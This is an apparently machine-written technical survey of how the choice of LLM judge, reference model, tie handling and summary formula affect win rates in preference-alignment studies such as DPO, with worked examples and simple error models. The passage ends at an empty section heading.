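# How the choice of evaluator affects win rates in preference alignment

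## How a win rate is produced and what it leaves out

Preference alignment is the part of training that moves a language model towards the answers people prefer. It uses a set of comparisons, each made of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they optimise the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons. It widens the gap between the probability of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one, relative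 to a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO now has many variants, but Lambert considers the choice among them far less important than the initial model and the data, so the differences an evaluation has to detect are often small.

Most of the requests involved have no answer key. Nobody can mark a piece of travel advice right or wrong, but a reader can usually pick the better of two pieces, and the share of prompts on which a method's answer comes out better is its win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a formal reason for relying on this figure. They ask which scores for a model follow from preference data alone, and set two conditions. With one prompt and one answer on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the tested answer wins. With many prompts and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that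 only a form of win rate meets both conditions. In its plainest version:

win rate = average of P(*y* beats *y*₀, given *x*), over prompts *x*, the tested model's answers *y* and the reference model's answers *y*₀

The reference model is the fixed model whose answers are compared with those of every tested method. The judge, or evaluator, is the person or model that supplies P. Changing the judge changes P, so win rates from two judges estimate different quantities even when the prompts and answers are the same. The proof justifies using a win rate but does not establish whose preferences it should measure.

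### From human judges to model judges

At first, people made these comparisons, which took time and money. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, were the first to study systematically whether a language model could do it instead. MT-Bench is their set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena is their website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%.

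The same paper describes a cheaper alternative, in which the judge gives a single answer a mark out of ten. Zheng and colleagues warn that these marks will probably fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, though they did not test this in the paper. Single marks are also coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 distinct values. Scoring answers separately left 59.8% of pairs tied, while comparing the same pairs directly left 3.9% tied.

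### One prompt through the pipeline

Huang and Galatolo (2026) give an example of current practice in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*. They propose CA-ZODPO, a version of DPO that needs less memory, and use it to train a small Qwen model. One of their reference models is the starting model, which had been trained only to imitate preferred answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

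Suppose one of the 500 test prompts is "How do I clear a wasps' nest?" The CA-ZODPO model and the SFT model each write an answer of at most 512 tokens (word fragments), with the same sampling settings. A program pastes the question and both answers into a judge prompt and sends it to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The judge prompt contains instructions to compare the answers briefly on helpfulness and harmlessness, then give a verdict of A, B or tie.

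The program then sends the pair again with the answers swapped to account for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Near-equal answers make this a hard test, and those judges are long out of date, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still reports a slight bias towards the first answer in GPT-4.1 nano.

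The verdicts from the two orders must be combined into one. Huang and Galatolo count a win only when a model comes out ahead in both orders, and they treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Zheng and colleagues had called this the conservative option; they also suggested assigning positions at random so that the bias averages out over many prompts. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) averages the win rates from the two orders. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, discard contradictory pairs. In an ordinary case where the judge picks the tested model's answer in one order and declares a tie in the other, averaging gives that model three quarters of a win, while the conservative rule gives it no win.

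Order-swapped judging does not correct length bias, the tendency to prefer a longer answer whatever its content, because the longer answer is longer in both positions. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Alignment training can make answers longer, which judges with this bias favour. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), a study of direct Nash optimisation, the average answer grew to 7,506 characters, more than five times the base model's length.

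The program counts the wins, ties and losses across all 500 prompts. CA-ZODPO won 34.6% of its comparisons against the SFT model, tied 36.8% and lost 28.6%.

### Four summaries of the same verdicts

Readers usually want one number, and there are four common ways to calculate it from the percentages of wins (W), ties (T) and losses (L). The table applies each formula to a 40/30/30 example and to two results from Huang and Galatolo against the SFT model.

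| Summary | Formula | Example (40/30/30) | CA-ZODPO (34.6/36.8/28.6) | Ordinary DPO (26.6/55.0/18.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | W | 40% | 34.6% | 26.6% |
| Half-tie win rate | W + T/2 | 55% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Decisive win rate | W / (W + L) | 57.1% | 54.7% | 59.1% |
| Net margin | W − L | +10 points | +6.0 points | +8.2 points |

One set of verdicts thus yields a win rate of 40%, 55% or 57.1%. The raw win rate of 40% is a lead even though it is below 50%, because the opponent won only 30%. In the last two columns, CA-ZODPO leads ordinary DPO by eight points on the raw win rate but trails it on the other three measures, because the judge recorded far more ties for ordinary DPO and the raw win rate treats a tie like a loss.

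Because W, T and L add up to 100, the half-tie win rate equals 50 plus half the net margin, so these two measures always rank methods in the same order. The decisive win rate falls on the same side of 50% as the half-tie rate, but it magnifies the lead when ties are common, so it can rank methods differently.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) provides another example. Its human assessors could also mark both answers as failures. A model fine-tuned on curated examples beat the baseline by 51.3% to 14.4%. After a further round of DPO, it beat the same baseline by 45.8% to 12.7%. The raw win rate fell by 5.5 points because the share of ties and double failures grew. The decisive win rate, which excludes both, hardly changed (78.1% before DPO and 78.3% after). When the two trained models were compared directly, the one with DPO won more often.

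### One name, several calculations

Papers use all of these and often call each of them a win rate. In Huang and Galatolo, the term means the raw rate, printed beside the loss rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) defines it as wins plus half the ties. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula under the column heading "Win" and explains it in the caption. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) calls this measure the "expected win rate", and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it the "adjusted win rate". Zheng and colleagues plot the decisive win rate, which excludes ties. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) reports two measures side by side, labeled "Net Win" and "Decisive Win".

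Huo and colleagues use a fifth formula, which divides wins by the number of pairs that pass the order check, including declared ties. In the 40/30/30 example, this gives 40% if the judge declared all 30 ties in both orders. If all 30 came from contradictory verdicts, those pairs are excluded and the result is 57.1%. A reader who sees only the triple cannot tell which figure the formula would produce.

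A win rate also depends on the opponent. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, one DPO-trained Mistral model has a raw win rate of 5.85% against GPT-4o and 24.63% against a second reference model. The paper lists an earlier team's results for context but warns that they are not comparable with its own, because the earlier team used a different reference model, judge and starting model. It also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for differences in answer length. For the larger Mixtral model, this correction raises the win rate against GPT-4o from 18.76% to 23.09% and lowers it against the second reference model from 50.68% to 41.78%.

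A win rate does not record how much better the winning answer was, so a narrow preference and an obvious one both count as a single win. *Before the Action* (2026) recovers some of this information with a five-level verdict, in which "significantly better" counts as a full win and "better" as three quarters of one.

### Measures of agreement and strength

Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges give the same verdict on the same item, beyond what chance would produce; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Two judges can produce almost identical win rates even when their kappa is middling. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, one method's win rate was 62.28% with one OpenAI judge and 62.21% with another, and the kappa between them was 0.61. The judges disagreed on a fair number of prompts, but their disagreements nearly cancelled out in the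 average.

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho compare two rankings, so judge checks usually apply them to methods rather than single prompts. Tau is the share of pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient calculated on rank positions. Both range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The unit of comparison varies, so it needs checking each time. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, uses tau to compare how judges rank four answers to the same prompt, and finds 0.48 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

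Bradley–Terry strengths condense many pairwise results into one number per model. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability e^β*ᵢ* / (e^β*ᵢ* + e^β*ⱼ*), where β is a model's strength, and fits the strengths to the observed wins. This is a strong assumption. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then A must beat C with probability of about 0.778, which may not be true of real preferences. Huang and Galatolo's results depart slightly from the assumption. Ordinary DPO has the larger net margin against the SFT model, but CA-ZODPO narrowly beats ordinary DPO in direct comparison, with 34.2% wins to 33.0% losses. No single set of strengths reproduces both results, though chance could easily account for the discrepancy.

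### Number, sign and order

"The result is robust to the judge" can mean that changing the judge leaves the win rate the same, keeps the same side ahead in a comparison, or preserves the order of several methods. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

The exact win rate is the part of a result most sensitive to the choice of evaluator. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a trained model with its base version using four model judges, which gave the trained model raw win rates from 56.7% to 62.0%. The human majority gave it 50.7%, but humans also called more ties and gave the base model only 8.7%, so they too clearly favoured the trained model. Even when the preferred model stays the same across evaluators, its lead can be very small. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*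 (2026) compared a personalised training method with the standard version using two judges and three judge prompts. On one dataset, the win rate stayed above 50% in all six combinations, but the lowest was 50.1%.

Changing the judge can change how methods rank by margin even when the same method wins each pairing. In an appendix, Huang and Galatolo repeat every comparison with a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and describe the overall pattern as the same. In each of the six pairings, the same method leads under both judges, but the order of the three trained methods by net margin against the SFT model changes.

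| Method against the SFT model | Net margin, 7B judge | Net margin, 32B judge |
|---|---|---|
| CA-ZODPO | +7.8 | +6.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| MeZO (random search directions) | −10.2 | −11.6 |

CA-ZODPO ranks first under the smaller judge, and ordinary DPO ranks first under the larger one. This reverses one of the three pairs, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33 and a Spearman's rho of 0.5, which are low values for a single swap between neighbours. The gaps between the two methods are 3.2 and 2.2 points, and with 500 prompts the standard error of each gap is about 3 points, so these data cannot settle whether the judges truly rank the methods differently. MeZO ranks last under both judges, by a margin too large for sampling error to explain.

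## Why the numbers can move while the order stays

Huang and Galatolo's two judges produced different margins in all six comparisons but the same leader in each. A simple model explains why this pattern is common and when to expect a reversal. It starts with a method's true win rate, which is the rate it would get from the people whose preferences matter. The judge alters that rate through random errors, habits that affect every method equally, and a bias toward particular methods. The model leaves out ties to keep the algebra short.

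### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose a method deserves to win on a share *p* of prompts, and the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whichever answer is better. The judge records a win when the method deserves one and the verdict is right, or when the method deserves a loss and the verdict is wrong:

recorded win rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = 1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 1/2)

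A judge's errors pull every win rate towards 50%, the rate that random choices would produce. The table applies the formula to three methods.

| True win rate | Judge with 10% errors | Judge with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 58% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% |
| 45% | 46% | 48% |

The two judges' win rates for the same method differ by up to eight points, but both judges produce the same ranking of the three methods and the same set of methods that beat the reference model. In the long run, the ranking and the set always match if *e* is below one half and is the same for every method.

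Smaller gaps are harder to detect with a limited number of prompts. The number of prompts needed to detect a given true gap grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the judge's error rate. A judge with 10% errors needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as a perfect judge, and one with 30% errors needs more than six times as many. A noisy judge can therefore put two methods in the wrong order by chance, even if it favours neither.

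Some judges stretch the gaps between systems instead. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) tested 48 judge set-ups on the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts and compared the results with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This may be because the human votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls their win rates towards the middle, or because judges recognise strong systems by shortcuts that they apply too consistently. The study could not determine which explanation was right. Like shrinking, stretching changes the numbers but keeps the order. The judges that stretched more also tended to rank the systems somewhat more accurately (a correlation of 0.55).

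The order can change if the judge's error rate differs between methods. Suppose method A has a true win rate of 70%, but its answers resemble the reference model's so closely that the judge gets 30% of the verdicts wrong. Method B has a true win rate of 65%, but its answers are easier to distinguish from the reference model's, so the judge gets only 10% wrong. The judge then records 58% for A and 62% for B. It is not biased toward B, and it correctly puts both methods above 50%, but it ranks them in the wrong order. For this reason, Gera and colleagues argue that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its rankings, which also depend on how its errors are distributed across systems.

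### Shared habits move every method together

Suppose a judge likes long answers, and all the tested methods write longer answers than the reference model by about the same amount. The judge's preference then raises each method's win rate by roughly the same number of points. Win rates of 48% and 46% might become 53% and 51%. The order and the two-point gap stay the same, but both methods now appear to beat a reference model that they actually lose to. A bias that affects all methods about equally can therefore change whether training appears to have helped without changing which method appears better.

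Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, make the same point formally. They define a judge's bias towards a model as the average score the judge gives it minus its true average score. If this bias is the same for every model, the ranking does not change, however large the bias.

### Extra support for one method can reverse the order

The third term, *d*, is the judge-method interaction: the extra points a judge gives a particular method beyond its habits towards all of them. With *h* for the shared habit, the full model for method *m* is:

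recorded win rate = 1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)(*pₘ* − 1/2) + *h* + *dₘ*

Suppose method A is truly better than method B. Subtracting B's recorded win rate from A's removes *h*:

recorded lead of A = (1 − 2*e*)(*p*_A − *p*_B) − (*d*_B − *d*_A)

The judge therefore ranks B above A when

*d*_B − *d*_A > (1 − 2*e*)(*p*_A − *p*_B)

For the order to reverse, the extra support for the weaker method must exceed the true gap after random errors have shrunk it. The next table works through an example in which the true gap between two methods is two points.

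| | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 56.0% | 54.0% | +2.0 |
| After 20% random errors | 53.6% | 52.4% | +1.2 |
| After a shared habit worth 3 points | 56.6% | 55.4% | +1.2 |
| After 1.5 points of extra support for B | 56.6% | 56.9% | −0.3 |

On 500 prompts, a lead of 1.2 points is six verdicts, so a slight bias toward B's style is enough to reverse the order. A judge that made no random errors would need more than two points of extra support for B to do the same. Noise therefore makes a biased judge more likely to reverse the order, even though noise alone favours neither method. If the methods were truly 20 points apart, the same noisy judge would need more than 12 points of extra support. Adding prompts does not help, because it reduces sampling error but does not change *d*.

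Extra support can come from any difference between the methods that affects the judge's choices, such as length, formatting or a shared model family. Gera and colleagues measured this bias by subtracting human win rates from each judge's win rates, after correcting for the stretching described above. Most judges strongly favoured a model called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th and the judges gave a median rank of 38th. Judges whose biases varied more from system to system tended to rank the systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). The people and the judges saw different prompts of a similar kind, which may account for part of the measured bias.

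The Athene result also shows a limit of judge swaps. If two judges overrate a method by the same amount, replacing one with the other changes nothing, and the result looks robust. A single judge's verdicts can't reveal its bias either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for features such as how elaborate an answer is. In this model, the comparisons can't show how much of a win comes from quality and how much from the judge's taste in presentation, so the split depends on the analyst's starting assumptions. A statistical correction for length therefore requires assuming how much a longer answer deserves to win.

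A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two methods in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true verdicts at a rate *r* can be biased by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. In the worst case it overrates one model by that much and underrates another by the same amount, so without further assumptions only gaps above 2(1 − *r*) guarantee the order. For a judge with 85% agreement, that threshold is 30 points. To guarantee the order of two methods two points apart, the judge would need 99% agreement on each of them. Real judges rarely make all their mistakes in the most damaging direction, but an agreement rate alone cannot rule it out.

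The same paper describes a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose a binary classifier judges a set of better classifiers, each of which is right on every item the judge gets right. They can improve only on items the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks every improvement as a mistake and gives the best classifier the lowest score. This case is extreme, but the mechanism matters whenever a new method improves in a way its judge cannot recognise.

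### What recalibration can repair

When a new judge produces different numbers, one response is to score some items with both judges and work out a conversion from old scores to new ones. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, explain when this can work. They consider judges that score one text at a time, and write the score that version *v* of a judge gives to text *x* as:

*sᵥ*(*x*) = *gᵥ*(*wᵥ* · *z*(*x*) + *bᵥ*)

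Here *z*(*x*) is a list of assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights *wᵥ* set how much each criterion counts, and *bᵥ* is a fixed offset. The function *gᵥ* turns the total into the reported score, and a higher total always gets a higher score. A new version can differ from the old one in its weights, its offset or its function *gᵥ*.

| Kind of change | What changes in the formula | Effect on scores | Recommended response |
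|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset *b* | All totals shift equally and the order stays | Recalibrate |
| Changed order | The balance between the weights *w* | Some pairs of texts swap places | Score everything again |
| Lost resolution | *g* becomes almost flat | Most texts get nearly the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Recalibration can fully repair only a moved origin. To see why it can't fully repair a changed order, suppose one answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for style, and another scores 6 for both. An old judge that weights the two criteria equally gives both answers 6. A new judge that puts 70% of the weight on accuracy gives them 6.8 and 6.0. A conversion table uses only the old score, so it must convert both sixes to the same number. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that, if the texts vary enough across the criteria, a conversion that preserves the old order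 can reproduce the new scores only when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. Otherwise the two judges order some pairs differently, and every such conversion gets at least one pair wrong. After a loss of resolution, the new scores contain too little information to be worth matching.

A conversion that always maps higher scores to higher scores cannot change which of two items comes first, so it doesn't affect which method wins. It helps with comparing numbers across judges or keeping a fixed pass mark.

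The formula describes single scores, so it has to be adapted for win rates. If a judge compares two answers by the difference between their totals, the offset cancels out, and a judge that has become uniformly stricter records the same wins as before. In pairwise comparisons, a moved origin corresponds to the shared habit *h*, a changed order to a change in the judge-method interaction *d*, and lost resolution to an error rate near one half or many ties. Zhang and Yang tested three model upgrades and found that each mostly fitted a different one of these three kinds of change. They also warn that a new version may read a text differently, which changes *z* itself, and the formula does not allow for that.

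### Rank correlation depends on how different the models are

Researchers often justify using a judge by reporting that its rankings correlate highly with those of humans or another judge. The number of reversed pairs implied by a given correlation depends on how many systems are ranked. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges on nine systems, which form 36 pairs, so a Kendall's tau of 0.889 means two reversed pairs and a tau of 0.667 means six. Three systems form only three pairs, so tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1.

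Tau gives easy and hard pairs equal weight. When models range from very weak to very strong, many pairs are easy, and any competent judge will order them correctly. Suppose there are five base models of clearly different strength, each with three variants trained by different preference methods. The 15 models form 105 pairs, of which only 15 compare variants of the same base model. A judge that always orders the base models correctly but chooses at random between variants of the same one has an expected tau of 90/105, or about 0.86. In a paper, this would look like strong validation, even though the judge's choices give no information about which preference method is better.

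*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) gives a milder example from search engines. Tau between human and model assessments was 0.89 over 75 systems, and removing the 15 weakest lowered it to 0.84. The drop is small, but the remaining 60 systems were still a broader field than a handful of variants of one model.

Sampling error is also more likely to change the order when methods are close together. If the standard error of a gap is 3 points, two methods that are truly 2 points apart will appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, while two methods 20 points apart almost never will.

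*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why mistakes on close pairs often do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by |Δ|, where Δ is the difference in strength between the two items. When Δ is 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, and the change is only 0.1. When Δ is 3, the stronger item wins 95.3% of the time, and the change is 3, thirty times as large. Random mistakes on close pairs also tend to cancel out over many comparisons, while a mistake on a pair far apart in strength usually indicates a real fault in the judge.

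A simulation tested the argument with judges that all agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time and differed only in where their errors fell. The more errors a judge made on far pairs, the worse its ranking was. Six real judges then ranked 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays, comparing each pair in both orders. On the reading texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after the swap for only 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the farthest quarter, compared with 72% and 90% for GPT-5.4-nano. The two judges' rankings still correlated almost equally with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on far pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.90. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few combinations.

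This is much more reassuring for a ranking of very different items than for a ranking of preference methods. Brocai and Becker would rather have a judge that gets far pairs right and falls back on something like length for close pairs than one that does the reverse. That choice is sensible for models that differ widely, but three DPO variants of one base model may have no far pairs, and the judge's preference for length would then decide the whole ranking. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more when researchers rank models of similar strength. A judge's record on a broad leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that it can rank variants of one model. That ability needs to be tested on models about as close as those in the study.

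### The reference model and the assumption of transitivity

Ranking methods by their win rates against one reference model also assumes that if A does better than B against that model, A would beat B directly. This is a form of transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The assumption can fail even when every verdict makes sense. Suppose that on 60 of 100 prompts the judge ranks A first, B second and the reference model last. On the other 40 it ranks B first, the reference model second and A last. B then ranks far above A, with a win rate of 100% against the reference model compared with A's 60%. In a direct comparison, however, A beats B on 60 prompts. The win rate against the reference model measures how often a model beats the reference, which can differ from how often it gives the best answer.

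Judges can also violate transitivity on a single prompt by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such violations in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed reference model. They had two judges compare answers from sets of three models, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, transitivity failed on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in strength and on 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it failed on 21% to 23% of prompts however far apart the models were. Answer order affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of prompts, which suggests that it was barely comparing the answers' quality. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes violated transitivity even where answer order made no difference, so position bias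 is only part of the cause.

Most of these contradictions disappear in the averages. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no case among 20 models where A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The sizes of the leads were still inconsistent. The judge rated GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o as equal (0.50), and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also have scored 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 0.72. Sampling error could explain part of a difference this small.

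Small discrepancies are still enough to reorder models whose scores are close. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference model, and only 20% of models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. Between any two lists, an average of 61% kept their rank. This measure is strict, since one swap between neighbours changes two ranks, but it shows how much a model's published rank can depend on the reference model. They propose a round-robin instead, which compares every model with every other and combines the results with a Bradley–Terry model. This raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.82 to 0.86 when both methods corrected for answer length.

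The reference model also determines how many prompts are useful. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts, about 866,000 comparisons. They checked how well a ranking based on one reference model matched the human ranking. Depending on the judge, the best and worst reference models differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in Kendall's tau. When they used all pairs instead of one reference model, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. This comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 reference models than among five judges. Even so, a study that tests several judges with only one reference model leaves a comparable source of variation untested.

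The strongest and weakest models were generally the worst reference models. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and prompts that they all lose cannot help rank them. On average, two models got different results against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the most informative reference model. If one of two models does better on 55% of the prompts where their results differ, detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. That requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the reference model and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

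Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that transitivity fails on individual prompts, but assume that it holds well enough on average. They advise comparing a new training method directly with the existing method it is meant to improve on, and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. With up to three models, they recommend comparing every pair, which requires no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside reference model. For preference alignment, this means that showing one DPO variant beats another requires a direct comparison, even if both have beaten the SFT model.

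### How many human labels a judge can save

A better reference model cannot remove a judge's extra support for one method, but human labels can measure it. Suppose a judge gives a method a win rate of 58% on 10,000 prompts. People label a random 500 prompts from the same source, and there the judge's win rate is four points higher than theirs. Subtracting the four points gives a corrected estimate of 54%. The general formula is:

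corrected win rate = judge's average on the large sample + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small sample

This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision still depends heavily on the small human sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with random samples and win-or-loss verdicts, an unbiased correction can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, however many judge verdicts are available. Here ρ is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts for the method under test.

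The paper's main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge can then at most halve the number of human labels a study needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

That condition suits a question-answering test better than a close contest between two methods. It fails, for example, when a method's true win rate is 54% and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. The general limit still applies and gives a similar figure. When the true win rate is 50% and the judge's errors are random, ρ equals 1 − 2*e*, the same factor that shrinks the gaps between methods. Each human label is then worth at most 1.2 labels with a judge error rate of 30%, 1.96 with 15%, and 2.8 with 10%. In the paper's check on MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts nearly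 doubled the value of the human labels for some models but never more than doubled it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

Larger savings in human labels are possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Each method needs its own human-labelled sample because the bias can differ between methods. Dorner and colleagues also give a target for the correction. With enough data, the ranking will be right if every method's remaining bias is smaller than half the smallest true gap between methods. If two methods are two points apart, the target is less than one point of bias for each.

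## What a tie means and how ties change the result

The error model so far allows only wins and losses, but a tie can be the most common verdict. With Huang and Galatolo's 32B judge, ordinary DPO tied with the SFT model on 55.0% of prompts. A tie in a results table can come from any of four events, each of which carries different information.

| Source of the tie | What it shows about the answers | What it shows about the judge |
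|---|---|---|
| The judge declares a tie | They may be equally good or equally bad | How readily it uses the tie option under these instructions |
| The two answer orders give opposite verdicts | They are often close in quality | It followed position, or its verdict was unstable |
| A program cannot read the judge's output | Nothing | It did not follow the required format |
| Two separate scores coincide | Any difference is too small for the judge's marks to register | Its marks are coarse |

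### Declared ties

The rate of declared ties depends heavily on the judge. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators declared ties in 14% to 18% of 13,952 comparisons between arguments, depending on the aspect of quality. Mistral-7B did so in up to 92% when its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?* (2026) tested small models on 258 pairs with known answers, including 54 true ties. A Gemma model identified none of the true ties. Qwen2.5 1.5B declared a tie on 35% of the true ties and 69% of the pairs that had a winner, so a tie from that model was, if anything, a sign that one option was better.

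A judge's instructions can also change how often it declares a tie. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept the judge and the answers fixed and changed only the instructions. GPT-4.1 compared answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts, in both orders. The default instructions told the judge to write its own answer first, look for errors and explain its reasoning. With a shorter version that asked only for the verdict, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other, but GPT-4.1 mini's average score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, on a scale where 50 is even. If ties had replaced wins and losses in proportion, the score would have moved towards 50 without passing it, so the change must have favoured o3-mini.

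Some evaluations remove the tie option. In *GenArena* (2026), which evaluates image generation, a judge allowed to declare ties picked the human favourite in 54.9% of the pairs where people had a preference. When it had to choose, it picked the favourite in 83.9%, so it could correctly judge many of the pairs it had called ties. Forcing a choice works less well when there is little difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), when models scored two answers separately, the scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models still picked winners when they had to, but for many of the near-equal pairs the winner changed between runs.

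### Ties from contradictory verdicts

A judge that never declares a tie can still produce them under order-swapped judging. Suppose a judge follows position on a share *b* of prompts, for example by always choosing the first answer, and decides the rest on content. On the first group its two verdicts contradict each other, and the conservative rule records a tie. If the tested method wins a share *p* of the prompts decided on content, the results are:

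wins = (1 − *b*)*p*, ties = *b*, losses = (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)

The table uses *p* = 0.6.

| Share decided by position | Wins/ties/losses | Raw win rate | Half-tie win rate | Decisive win rate | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60/0/40 | 60% | 60% | 60% | +20 |
| 20% | 48/20/32 | 48% | 58% | 60% | +16 |
| 50% | 30/50/20 | 30% | 55% | 60% | +10 |

The last two judges favour the tested method equally often on the prompts they decide by content, but their raw win rates differ by 18 points, while the decisive win rate is 60% for both. The half-tie win rate equals 1/2 + (1 − *b*)(*p* − 1/2), which is the earlier formula for random errors with error rate *b*/2. A judge that follows position on half the prompts therefore shrinks gaps as much as one that is wrong at random on a quarter of them.

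Other rules for combining the two orders give different results. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random when the orders disagree, which on average gives the half-tie win rate but adds some noise. If the judge declares a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other, Yorke records a full win. Counting these mixed cases as ties reduced the share of prompts whose outcome changed on an identical rerun from 21.2% to 19.3%.

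Contradictory verdicts can come from random error as well as position bias. A judge with no position bias that errs at random in 20% of its calls will contradict itself on 32% of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). With *p* = 0.6, it records 40% wins, 32% ties and 28% losses. Running the same order twice helps to separate the two causes. If verdicts change as often on a rerun as after a swap, position is probably not responsible.

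### When close pairs tie more often

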